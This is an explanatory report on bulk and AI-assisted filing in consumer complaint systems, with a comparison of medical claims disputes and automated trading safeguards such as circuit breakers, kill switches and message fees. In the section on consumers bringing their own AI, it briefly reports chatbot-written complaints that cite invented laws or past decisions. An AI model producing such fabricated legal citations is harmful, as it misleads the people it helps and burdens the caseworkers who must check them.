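The CFPB began to change its complaint form on February 4, 2026, about a week after the credit bureaus' trade association had asked for changes. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help*, new warnings tell consumers to dispute credit report errors with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days, and they appear even to people complaining about a mortgage or a debt collector. The CFPB announced broader measures on June 24, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB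 Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

| Measure | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| New users must verify an email address and a mobile phone number | In place |
| Third parties must disclose their involvement | Clearer instructions and new categories in place |
| Consumers must dispute with the credit bureau first | Notice in place |
| Companies receive standard definitions for classifying their responses | In place |
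| The form checks that the consumer's address is valid | Planned |
| Credit bureaus can quickly return a complaint if there was no earlier dispute | Under consideration |
| Companies can return complaints from users who appear to abuse the process | Under consideration |

The National Consumer Law Center argues that no law requires people to go to the credit bureau first. About 30% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 concerned improper use of a report, such as a company looking at it without permission, and the dispute process is not designed for those complaints. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the center adds that the CFPB has not explained how it would tell abuse from a legitimate complaint.

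It may also be hard to establish whether a consumer has already filed a dispute. About 90% of consumers whose complaints concern errors or failed investigations say they have. In mid-2025 Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of them and TransUnion for about 30%, while Experian's figure was usually higher than the consumers' own. The three companies receive similar complaints, so consumers' dishonesty can't explain the wide range. The companies must be keeping records or matching complaints to them in very different ways. If a credit bureau could return any complaint for which it found no earlier dispute, it would have less work if its records were poor.

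The warnings probably deter people more than they deter software. The center estimates that reading three extra pages, at a minute each, would take consumers 300,000 hours a year. An agent could click through them in seconds. The phone check should be harder for a bulk filer to get around, because the filer would need either a working number for each customer or the customer's help. It also excludes people without a mobile phone. The trade association also wanted to limit the number of complaints from one phone number, which would affect households where several adults share a phone. The CFPB did not include such a limit in its June announcement.

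There seem to be no published figures yet on how these measures have affected the number of complaints, and even a large drop would not show whether the missing complaints were fraudulent. In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints, which people had been able to make public for over a decade. Jacobs (2026) reports in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* that the agency called them a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". That is true, but outside researchers could have searched those accounts for copied text, one of the few ways to test the CFPB's claim about bulk filing.

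### The British fee for bulk filers

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms as a free alternative to court. Some consumers hire a professional representative, either a law firm or a claims management company, which typically keeps part of any compensation. Until April 2025 these representatives paid nothing to file a case, while the financial firm paid the ombudsman £650 whether it won or lost. A financial firm facing a weak £300 complaint would therefore save money by paying the £300 before the case reached the ombudsman.

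Since April 1, 2025, representatives have had to pay to file cases with the ombudsman. In the first year, they could file ten for free and paid £250 for each one after that. The representative got £175 back if the ombudsman upheld the complaint; otherwise, the financial firm's fee fell by £175, to £475. Consumers who file for themselves still pay nothing, and Legal Futures' *Lawyers making “fewer but better” complaints to FOS* notes that charities, family members and free advice organizations are exempt.

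The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* reviews the first year of charging, which ended in March 2026. Only 43 representatives had to pay, while another 443 stayed within their ten free cases.

| | Represented, 2024/25 | Represented, 2025/26 | Direct, 2024/25 | Direct, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 85,230 | 7,117 | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Upheld | 25% | 37% | 35% | 30% |
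| Abandoned | 19% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Still open in May 2026 | 2% | 38% | 1% | 26% |

Represented cases fell by about 78,000, or 92%, and direct cases rose by 14%. The share upheld in 2025/26 covers only the first nine months. A case is abandoned if the ombudsman closes it because the consumer has stopped replying. More of the open cases may still be abandoned, but probably not enough to bring the abandoned share back to 19%. Consumers can also withdraw a case by telling the ombudsman they no longer wish to pursue it. The share of represented cases withdrawn stayed at 14% of closed cases.

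Another change, besides the fee, was that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, had paused the handling of complaints about hidden commissions on car loans while it planned a compensation scheme. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 400 of these cases in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 14,400 a year earlier. Over the same period, cases of all kinds brought by representatives fell from 29,300 to 2,100, so the pause could account for up to half of that drop. The pause does not directly explain the figures in the table, which exclude car loan commission cases.

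The fee may not be the only cause of these changes. When the ombudsman introduced it, it also began using an online form that requires representatives to supply the necessary information at the start, which may partly explain why the cases improved. Complaints about unaffordable loans fell from 13,200 in the last quarter of 2024 to 4,800 in the last quarter of 2025, and the review does not separate the effect of the fee from the end of a wave of similar claims. Representatives may also have filed early to avoid the fee, which would have raised the previous year's count. Still, represented cases fell by 92% while direct cases rose, which is strong evidence that the fee had an effect.

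### Why a refund discourages weak cases

A representative pays £250 and gets £175 back if it wins. If the chance of winning is *p*, the expected fee is 250 − 175*p* pounds.

| Chance of winning | Expected fee per case | Expected fee for each case won |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £206 | £825 |
| 60% | £145 | £242 |

The last column matters most to a representative that earns money only from cases it wins. At a 25% chance of winning, it has to file four cases on average to win one, and the fees for all four come to £825. A nonrefundable fee would also make each win cost more when cases are weak, but the difference would be smaller. If every case cost £206, each win would still cost £825 at a 25% chance, but it would cost £344 at a 60% chance rather than £242. Compared with that flat fee, the refund makes strong cases cheaper without making weak ones cheaper.

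If the representative keeps 30% of the compensation and has no other costs, a case with a 25% chance of winning is worth filing only if the compensation could exceed £2,750. With a 60% chance, the threshold is about £806. Before the fee, any amount would have been enough.

This method depends on someone independent deciding who was right. If the CFPB charged a refundable fee under its present system, the company complained about would effectively decide whether to refund it.

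### Good cases that nobody files

The fee also discourages strong cases about small sums. A 60% chance of £500 is worth £90 to a representative on a 30% commission, less than the expected fee of £145. Even a certain win is not worth filing if the award is under £250. Representatives told the ombudsman that they had dropped lower-value cases, and that some vulnerable people would not complain without their help. Paying £250 upfront and waiting for the refund also strained representatives' finances. Since April 2026 most representatives have paid only when a case closes, and a £2,000 yearly allowance has replaced the ten free cases.

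The ombudsman concludes that the evidence "does not suggest a reduction in access to justice", but its own figures cast some doubt on this. If it had upheld 25% of the represented cases filed in 2024/25 and 37% of those filed in 2025/26, successful represented cases would have fallen from about 21,300 to 2,600. Successful direct cases would also have fallen slightly, from about 54,800 to 53,500, because the rise in cases did not offset the lower share upheld. These estimates are rough, since many recent cases are still open and the published rates may exclude withdrawn ones. But they suggest that thousands of complaints that would once have succeeded did not reach the ombudsman.

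Some of those consumers may have received compensation without needing the ombudsman. Financial firms say the complaints they receive directly have not fallen in the same way, so representatives are still complaining to them. It is unclear whether the firms now settle more of these complaints, because some representatives reported more settlements, some fewer and some little change.

Some evidence supports the ombudsman's view too. In surveys of about 450 users before the fee and 450 after it, the share from working-class or non-working households rose from 41% to 49%. Staff also recorded 52,900 customers as vulnerable, up from 32,000, though they had recently been trained to recognize vulnerability, which would raise the number anyway. Consumers who win without a representative also keep all of their compensation.

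### When consumers bring their own AI

The fee applies to representatives because they used to file most of the weak cases in bulk. A consumer with a chatbot can now write a long legal complaint for free. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026), the ombudsman's chief operating officer reports that up to a third of a small sample of consumers' responses to its initial assessments appeared to be written by AI or with a lot of help from it. Harris does not explain how staff identified these responses, so the figure is only a rough indication.

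Some of these responses were useful, since AI can help people who struggle with English or with organizing their thoughts. Others cited invented laws or past decisions, which caseworkers then had to check. The most extreme examples came from professional representatives, some of whom sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Harris says such material is not yet a major operational problem for the industry. Mark Buck, chief executive of GSI Group, is more worried. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (Buck, 2026), he warns that AI-written complaints can look authoritative and complex with little evidence behind them.

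A fee per case can prevent some contests from starting, but it gives representatives no reason to keep these replies short, because they pay the same for 200 pages as for two. In the contest over a $1,000 claim, both sides wrote more pages when writing became cheaper, and the fee doesn't remove that incentive once a contest has started.

Charging representatives a fee should still help limit the number of cases, because a representative can recruit thousands of clients and file for all of them, while an ordinary consumer has only a few disputes with banks and insurers. But the total could still grow a lot if many more people complain. The 14% rise in direct cases may partly reflect AI, but some of these consumers would previously have hired a representative, and the ombudsman had spent £350,000 on publicising its free service. The share of direct cases upheld fell from 35% to 30%, which could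 mean that AI was encouraging weaker complaints or that consumers were filing weak cases that representatives would previously have filed.

A company could also avoid the fee by selling software that writes the complaint and letting the customer submit it, as some US companies already do with appeal packets for patients. The ombudsman would count this as a direct case. British officials would then have the CFPB's problem of distinguishing a consumer with a good tool from a business filing under many names.

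Evidence from other British complaint services is mixed. The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints about estate and letting agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause, along with housing reform and greater awareness of consumers' rights. Research for the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, found that AI was more likely to influence people not to complain than to complain (Rose, 2026, *LeO*). A chatbot that tells people when they have no case could spare an ombudsman some of the weak complaints that a fee is meant to prevent. But if it is wrong, it will also discourage people with good cases, who will not appear in any complaint figures.

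## Where does the comparison with trading hold, and where does it fail?

Programs react to one another in both trading and claims, but the two fields differ in how quickly trouble can spread and whom it harms. Filings multiplied in medical arbitration and credit report complaints, yet neither system collapsed in an afternoon as share prices did in 2010.

| | Automated trading | Medical claims and appeals |
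|---|---|---|
| Speed of response | Millionths of a second to minutes | Days to months for an appeal, often longer for a change of rules |
| What links the parties | Public prices that everyone sees at once | Contracts between pairs of organizations, shared software, and a limited supply of reviewers |
| What stops a loop | Traders run out of money or withdraw, or a circuit breaker halts trading | A final level of appeal ends each case, but nothing automatically ends a rise in new cases |
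| What a failure looks like | A price crash, or a program that floods the market with orders | A growing backlog, or a faulty rule that denies thousands of claims |
| Who is hurt | Mainly investors and trading firms, who lose money | Patients who wait for care, and doctors and hospitals that wait for payment |

### Speed and the links between programs

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives a general account of how interacting programs become unstable. It treats the programs and their surroundings as a single system that changes over time, and if the programs learn, their strategies change too. Such a system may settle down, but it can also move further and further in one direction, repeat a cycle, behave chaotically, or shift abruptly after a small outside change. For example, a common learning method that reliably finds the best strategy for one program can cycle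 through strategies without settling when several programs use it against each other.

A similar cycle could happen in billing. An insurer tightens its review of one diagnosis, hospitals rely more on another, the insurer shifts its review to that one, and the first diagnosis becomes profitable again. Both sides would keep paying for new software even if neither bills nor denials rose for long.

Hammond and colleagues consider speed the distinguishing feature of flash crashes. Competition forces trading firms to use programs that act much faster than their human supervisors, who struggle to intervene in time. The researchers expect more instability wherever more fast-moving agents operate. By that reasoning, medical disputes are safer than markets for now. Agents might exchange documents within minutes, but a feedback loop also requires insurers to change their rules or hospitals to change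 how they bill, which usually takes much longer.

Their evidence does not cover claims and appeals. They acknowledge that research on these dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games with simple AI systems. They list financial markets, power grids and battlefields as places where instability could be dangerous, but not insurance claims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to claims, arguing that AI agents could bring fast, large-scale feedback loops to fields outside high-frequency trading. Its example is a small price cut that makes many shopping agents switch sellers at once. Both works give good reasons to look for instability in claims, but neither measures it there.

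The links between the parties are also weaker than in a market. A large sale of futures changes a price that every trading program can read. When an insurer denies a claim, usually only the patient and the provider find out, so other hospitals' software has nothing to react to.

Insurers' rules also differ a great deal. *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions* (League, Shepard and Wagner, 2026) examined private insurers' claims in Massachusetts from 2013 to 2020. For many routine services, such as blood draws, some insurers nearly always refused to pay and others rarely refused. This variation is wasteful because every billing office has to learn each insurer's rules, but it also makes one insurer's bad rule unlikely to spread to the rest. That protection would weaken if many insurers bought the same reviewing software, or different products that make the same mistakes.

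### How much activity provokes more activity

Trading researchers measure the strength of a feedback loop with the branching ratio, which they call *n*. Suppose a news report leads to one trade and *n* is 0.5. That trade provokes half a trade on average, which provokes a quarter of a trade, and so on. The total is

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *n*)

as long as *n* is below 1. One outside event therefore leads to 2 actions in all when *n* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 20 when it is 0.95. If *n* stayed at 1 or above, the average total would have no limit.

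*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated *n* for the E-mini, the futures contract at the center of the 2010 crash. It used about 24 million price changes from 1998 to 2010 and a model called a Hawkes process, in which events arrive at a background rate and each one temporarily raises the chance of another. In this model, *n* is the expected number of extra events that one event directly causes.

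They found that *n* rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, as automated trading spread. During the 2010 crash it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, which means the number of actions per outside event rose from fewer than 4 to 20. Nine days earlier, prices had dropped by a similar amount after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, but *n* had stayed in its normal range. It therefore seemed that *n* could be used to distinguish a market reacting to news from a market reacting to itself.

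Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that *n* had stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They attributed the earlier result to its short time windows. Filimonov and Sornette had analyzed 10 to 30 minutes at a time, so they missed any reaction that took longer. As trading sped up, more reactions fell inside the window, and *n* appeared to rise. Hardiman and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating a market in which *n* was always 1 and only the speed changed. Applying the earlier method to this market produced a similar rising curve.

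Filimonov and Sornette answered that longer periods cause the opposite error, because outside conditions have time to change. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), they fitted the model to random events that did not provoke one another but whose rate changed from time to time. The estimate was near 1, although the true value was 0. The two teams agree that fast reactions became more common but disagree about whether the total amount of provoked activity grew.

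*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) shows that the branching ratio can exceed 1 for a while and then fall back, as it does in an epidemic, without the number of events becoming infinite. In one set of simulations, the ratio was 0.65 most of the time and 1.35 during a short outburst. The usual method typically gave a single value of 0.96, which would suggest a system always close to instability. Sornette's method can date the outburst and usually distinguish it from a surge with an outside cause.

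### Measuring the ratio for claims

Nobody seems to have measured *n* for disputes over medical claims. Actuaries do use Hawkes processes, but to model insurance losses that arrive in clusters after events such as natural disasters and cyber incidents, as in *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (2025).

A rough estimate would not require much data. Hardiman and Bouchaud describe a shortcut in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) that uses only the number of events in each period. If filings arrive independently, the variance of the monthly count equals its average. If filings provoke one another, they come in clusters and the variance is larger. For periods long enough to include most reactions,

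*n* ≈ 1 − √(average / variance)

Suppose an insurer receives an average of 100 appeals a month. A variance of 100 gives an *n* of 0, and a variance of 400 gives 0.5.

The estimate can easily mislead. In the same example, suppose appeals never provoke one another, but outside causes make the expected number 50 in half of the months and 150 in the other half. The average is still 100, but the variance is 2,600, and the formula gives an *n* of 0.80 even though its true value is zero. A new drug, a lower filing fee or a popular video about appeals could be mistaken for feedback. Using shorter periods does not solve this problem, because a reaction to an appeal can take months. A reliable estimate would need several years of dated filings and a record of what else changed.

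Researchers have begun to apply these methods to administrative records. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) estimates *n* from counts of bankruptcies, where the economic cycle could cause the same false result. The closest work on disputes, *A Two-Time-Scale Hawkes Process for Modeling Multi-Stakeholder Court Case Dynamics* (Kadzelashvily, Daw and Yom-Tov, 2026), models about 29,000 Israeli court cases over compensation for road accidents and finds a branching ratio of about 0.98.

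This ratio mostly reflects the length of the cases, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Kadzelashvily and colleagues assumed that every action in a case stems from the one that opened it. With an average of 54 actions per case, that assumption gives a ratio of 1 − 1/54, or about 0.98. They also scaled the ratio down whenever it reached 1, so their method could not have found a case that grows without limit. The method also leaves out new cases that result from old ones, which matter more for escalation.

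The breakdown of who reacts to whom is more informative. On average, each action by the plaintiff directly provoked 0.14 actions by the defendant, while each action by the defendant directly provoked only 0.01 by the plaintiff. Actions by either side provoked far more activity from the judge and court staff. In a medical dispute, the insurer is both the opponent and the first judge, so more of the reactions would be directly between the two sides.

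For claims, we don't know how many further denials each appeal provokes. If each appeal provoked one, the Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 11.5% would give an *n* of 0.115 for the full round, and 1,000 original denials would grow to about 1,130. If people appealed half of all denials and insurers reacted the same way, 1,000 denials would grow to 2,000.

### Why one claim cannot loop forever

Hammond and colleagues mention two simple programs that once priced a biology textbook on Amazon at $24 million by repeatedly adjusting their prices in response to each other. Evidently nothing limited how many times the programs could respond.

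The appeals procedure ends after one or two internal appeals and, if the dispute qualifies, an external review. Two agents that answered instantly would only reach that point sooner. Going to court adds further stages, but it costs too much for most claims.

The limit applies to formal appeals, so a billing office can still correct a claim and send it again, and an insurer can still ask for another document. Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues studied such exchanges in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, looking at claims that insurers denied and physicians resubmitted for the same visit. Automation could make these exchanges longer. Even so, each claim is worth a fixed amount, and arguing about it does not by itself create another claim.

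Serious escalation therefore has to happen through new filings, changed rules and retrained models. For example, an insurer notices more appeals for a treatment and demands more documents for it. Hospitals then change how they describe the next thousand patients, and the insurer later trains a new model on those records. Each step can take months, and a final ruling in a single case does not interrupt the process.

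The best evidence for this kind of reaction comes from traditional Medicare, which hires private contractors to process its claims. Over several years the government merged the contractors' regions, so some doctors came under a stricter contractor for reasons unrelated to their billing. League (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Consolidation in Health Care*, used these changes as a natural experiment. The stricter contractors denied 20% more claims. Doctors' charges then rose gradually and were 6.1% to 7.6% higher after 18 months.

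Medicare would have spent about 1.1% less if doctors had not reacted. Instead, it was spending 4.0% to 4.5% more by the end of the 18 months, although the average increase over the whole period was too small to distinguish from zero. League also found that practices adopted more electronic health records, which can help them document and bill for more. The data end in 2017, so the reaction did not require language models. With newer software, the reaction might take less than 18 months.

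This helps fill a gap in the evidence on hospital billing, where no study has tracked coding after an insurer began to downcode. But it shows only half of a loop. The contractors don't pay for the care themselves, so they had no direct financial reason to respond to the higher charges with still more denials. League theorizes that insurers would do so, in an "administrative arms race", but the study didn't observe this.

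### A queue instead of a crash

Too many sell orders in a market push the price down, but appeals to an insurer have no price that can adjust, so too many of them create a backlog.

Suppose 110 cases arrive each week and reviewers decide 100. The backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. If reviewers take cases in order, a new case then waits more than five weeks. The change in any one week is small, but around week 43 the wait passes 30 days, the legal limit for deciding an ordinary appeal over care not yet given. Around week 86 it passes 60 days, the limit for an appeal over care already given.

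One side then begins to win cases because the other missed a deadline, as already happens in some medical arbitration and credit report disputes, so the side with faster software can win without a better argument.

A backlog can also grow faster as it gets larger, because waiting cases can lead to duplicate filings. If one in 50 waiting cases leads to a duplicate each week, the backlog after a year is about 900 instead of 520. Backlogs are also slow to clear. Even without duplicates, raising output to 110 decisions a week only stops the growth, and clearing 520 cases within a year takes 120 a week. By contrast, most share prices recovered within half an hour in 2010.

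Some anecdotal evidence points to this kind of pressure. Healthcare Brew (2025) quotes Butt, a co-founder of the startup Penguin Ai, who says insurers have "humans responding to this deluge of appeals" from software that appeals everything. Butt's company sells AI to the industry and benefits if insurers feel outmatched. Published national appeal rates do not yet show such a surge.

More filings do not always mean longer waits. Arbitrators of medical bills, who earn a fee per case, became faster as filings rose. But an insurer's appeals department earns nothing extra for deciding more appeals. If the backlogged appeals are for care not yet given, the insurer may even save money while patients wait.

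### When one rule is wrong

Faulty software caused Knight Capital's losses in 45 minutes. A comparable mistake in insurance is a rule change that wrongly denies every claim of a certain kind. It could last much longer because the warning signs arrive slowly.

Suppose a new rule wrongly denies 2,000 claims a day. If people appeal three in every 1,000, as they do on the federal marketplace, the insurer receives six extra appeals for each day's errors, perhaps weeks later. After 30 days it has wrongly denied 60,000 claims. Billing offices would probably notice the missing payments before the appeals revealed a pattern, but each office would see only its own missing payments.

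In Massachusetts, 28% of denials were for services that the insurer refused more than 80% of the time, so an insurer that suddenly began denying nearly every claim for a blood test by mistake could seem to be applying an ordinary rule. Providers kept billing for the services that were usually refused, which suggests that, at least until 2020, their billing systems were not adapting quickly to insurers' decisions.

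No published study seems to document a faulty insurance rule in as much detail as regulators provided for Knight. The nearest evidence again comes from Medicare's change of contractors. In the month when a new contractor took over, the denial rate for one-doctor practices rose by about one percentage point, compared with an average of 7.7%. The increase for the largest groups was about a quarter as big and could have been due to chance. League attributes the difference to larger groups' investment in billing, which helps them adapt to new rules. The new rules may have worked as the contractors intended, so this evidence shows how a sudden change affects small practices rather than how a software error spreads.

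An insurer can repair some of the damage more completely than Knight could. It can find every claim the bad rule affected, run them again and pay the ones it should have paid. But these payments don't undo any harm to a patient who went without treatment in the meantime.

### What a pause costs patients

The five-second halt in 2010 delayed trades, and most traders could wait. Longer pauses can hurt an investor who urgently needs to sell, but the harm is still mainly financial. A pause in prior authorization can leave someone in pain or allow a disease to progress. A two-day pause on an urgent request would use up 48 of the 72 hours the law allows for a decision.

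POZ reports that Zena Wolf, a researcher at the Center for Health & Democracy, cited press investigations suggesting that Medicare's trial of AI review had delayed or denied care in some instances in each of its six states. These cases are not enough to establish how common the delays are or how many of the treatments were necessary.

Pausing payment after treatment is less dangerous, but it may still harm patients indirectly. Dunn and colleagues estimate that billing problems cost physicians 18% of their revenue from Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, compared with 4.7% for Medicare. According to League, they also found that doctors respond to high Medicaid denial rates by not accepting Medicaid patients. Small practices are least able to wait for money. When a stricter Medicare contractor took over, the number of one-doctor practices fell by 1.4% within a month,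 though most of the doctors seem to have joined larger groups rather than stopped working. League found no change in patients' death rates, but could not rule out a rise or fall of up to 1.9%.

The harm from a pause depends on what it stops. If an insurer suspends all automated decisions, patients whose requests it would have approved at once have to wait. If it suspends only automated denials, those approvals can continue while people examine the remaining requests. Hammond and colleagues suggest another option for unstable systems: returning to an earlier strategy when behavior crosses a set threshold. An insurer that went back to last month's rules could keep making decisions while it looked for the error, whereas a stock exchange cannot bring back the buyers who were there a minute earlier.

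## Which safeguards worked in trading?

The best-known safeguard against a crash is the trading halt, which gives buyers time to return. Regulators and exchanges have also made firms check their own programs, charged traders for sending too many messages, and tried to remove the advantage of being fastest.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | An index moves by a set percentage | Stops all trading | Speed |
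| Single-share pause | A share's price stays at a moving limit for 15 seconds | Stops trading in that share for five minutes | Speed |
| Deliberate delay | An order arrives | Holds the order for a fraction of a second | Speed |
| Message fee | A trader sends too many orders for each trade | Charges for the excess | Volume |
| Interval auction | A set time passes | Fills all waiting orders at one price | The payoff from being first |
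| Checks inside a firm | An order breaks a preset limit | Blocks the order or shuts off the program | A single firm's errors |

### Market-wide halts and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after share prices fell 45% in three months the previous summer. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, trading ended for the day.

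On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index reached the 7% limit at 1:33. On January 7, it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the market opened, and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute.

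Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a halt and so make the halt more likely. Suppose a fund has to sell 10,000 shares today and would normally spread the sales over the afternoon. When the index is down 6.5%, the fund may have only minutes left to trade, so it sells everything at once at a worse price. If many funds do the same, they push the loss to 7% and trigger the halt. China's two limits were close together, so after the first halt every seller knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day.

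In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a limit, but price falls did not become more frequent and ordinary volatility did not rise. More traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of waiting orders hardly changed. In a comparison period without the rule, the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt, but jumps did not become more likely as it approached that level. This makes the magnet effect plausible, but the evidence rests on only two days of halts, and another analysis of the same episode found no such effect.

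Evidence from other markets is also mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwanese and Korean shares. In US Treasury bond futures, however, prices tended to turn back before reaching the limit. Most of this research concerns daily price limits on single assets, because market-wide halts are rare. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled a market-wide halt in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the market approaches the trigger, and they report that market data support this.

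A fixed trigger level may contribute to the magnet effect, since traders can see exactly how far an index is from it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that a halt triggered by high volatility would weaken the effect.

A halt is also less useful when prices are falling for a good reason. It can give buyers time to return after a large, careless sale, but after bad news it mostly postpones the fall. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the January 2016 halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and added to volatility. Discussing the repeated US halts of March 2020, Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the 2024 model, told MIT Sloan that it was unclear whether the market needed to pause so often during a major economic shock.

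### Pauses for single shares

The five-second pause in futures trading during the 2010 crash did not stop some companies' shares from falling to a cent. US exchanges began halting trading in individual shares that June, and began replacing those halts in April 2013 with a more precise system called Limit Up-Limit Down.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes. No trade can then take place below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 and buyers do not take it within 15 seconds, the exchange where the company is listed declares a five-minute pause everywhere the shares trade. Trading restarts with an auction. The 15-second wait prevents a brief shortage of orders from causing a pause, and the limits move with the average so that the price can still adjust to news.

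*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by two SEC economists, compared the new system with the one it replaced. Pauses became less common for the largest companies and actively traded funds but more common for other shares. Most prices that reached a limit moved away from it within 15 seconds, so the short wait prevented many unnecessary pauses. But the number of canceled trades, which Moise and Flaherty used as a rough measure of trades at absurd prices, did not fall.

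After a pause, prices usually returned to within their earlier limits. This suggests many of the price movements came from a temporary lack of orders, the problem a pause is supposed to solve. But some of these prices would probably have recovered without a pause, and the study could not measure how many.

The system performed badly on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy were pushing down share prices worldwide. US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. That is an average of about four pauses per product.

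Other safeguards contributed to the trouble. Rules meant to prevent a sell-off kept nearly half of the shares that these funds held from trading at the New York Stock Exchange's normal opening, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. A market maker normally works out a fund's value from the prices of the shares it holds, so offering to buy the fund without those prices is risky. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* found that the pauses followed both a surge in trading and a withdrawal of the orders that other traders rely on.

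The limits were also sometimes wrong. If a security had no trade in the opening auction, the system centered its first limits on the midpoint between the opening bid and offer, which could be far from a realistic price. The exchanges found that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade. According to the SEC, a revised method took effect in July 2016. A pause therefore depends on a realistic reference price, which is hardest to find on mornings when pauses are most likely.

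### Checks inside the firm

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the checks must address mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. European rules also require a kill switch, which can cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders at once.

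These checks do not rely on market prices, so they can stop a faulty program before it moves a price. For example, Knight Capital's router sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders in 2012. A limit of 100 outgoing orders per customer order would have capped the total at 21,200.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed, so a legal requirement alone was not enough. The SEC found that Knight had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents without looking for their root causes. That year, Knight's chief executive had also not certified that its controls complied with the rule.

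The case for these checks rests mainly on failures like Knight's. The number of accidents they prevent is hard to measure, because a blocked order has no effect on the market. But they are cheap compared with a $460 million loss, and they do not create anything like the magnet effect, because other traders cannot see a firm's internal limits.

They do much less about a crash that involves many firms, because every program may be within its own limits while the programs' combined sales are too large for the remaining buyers.

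### Fees on excessive messages

Trading programs place and cancel many orders for each trade they complete. Exchanges have to process every order and cancellation, and some have started to charge for the excess. But market makers also need to change their orders often, and one that cannot afford to update an offer may protect itself by quoting a worse price.

The Oslo Stock Exchange tried to allow for this in September 2012, when it introduced a fee for traders who sent more than 70 orders for each trade over a month. The exchange did not count orders that stayed available for more than a second or that improved on the best price. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders with very high order-to-trade ratios reduced them. Before the fee, some had sent over 1,000 orders per trade in a single share. Spreads, volatility and the number of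 shares available at the best prices hardly changed.

Fees in Italy and Canada seem to have done more harm:

| Market | How the fee worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Monthly limit of 70 orders per trade, with exemptions for useful orders | Fewer messages, with spreads largely unchanged |
| Italy | Daily limit of 100 orders per trade, with no such exemptions | Spreads rose by 15% |
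| Canada | The charge for market surveillance began to depend on messages as well as trades | Spreads rose by 9% |

Jørgensen and colleagues think the exemptions explain why Norway did better. This makes sense because a trader in Oslo could avoid the fee by leaving orders in place longer, which also helps other investors. But the markets differed in other ways. Canadian traders, for example, did not know at first how the regulator would calculate their bills, and market makers there withdrew some of their orders.

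India introduced a message fee twice, once on all orders and once on only some. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas found in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?* that liquidity improved under the fee on all orders, while the narrower fee had little effect. Exemptions therefore do not always make a fee work better. A fee can reduce the number of messages, but whether investors benefit depends on which messages it removes.

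### Deliberate delays and interval auctions

The US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second. It can reprice some of the orders already on its books without that delay, so when prices move elsewhere, it can update those orders before a fast trader reaches them. The fastest trader still arrives first, because all traders wait equally long.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) reports that studies of such delays have reached different conclusions. Hu found that spreads narrowed after the SEC approved IEX as a national exchange, and that traders there faced less risk from better-informed rivals. When the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay, Chen, Foley and their coauthors found that liquidity fell across the market. Anderson and others studied the same change and found no market-wide effect, although TSX Alpha's regular users completed more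 of their orders. A delay on one exchange may help its own customers at the expense of investors elsewhere, so its benefits there don't reliably show how it affects the whole market.

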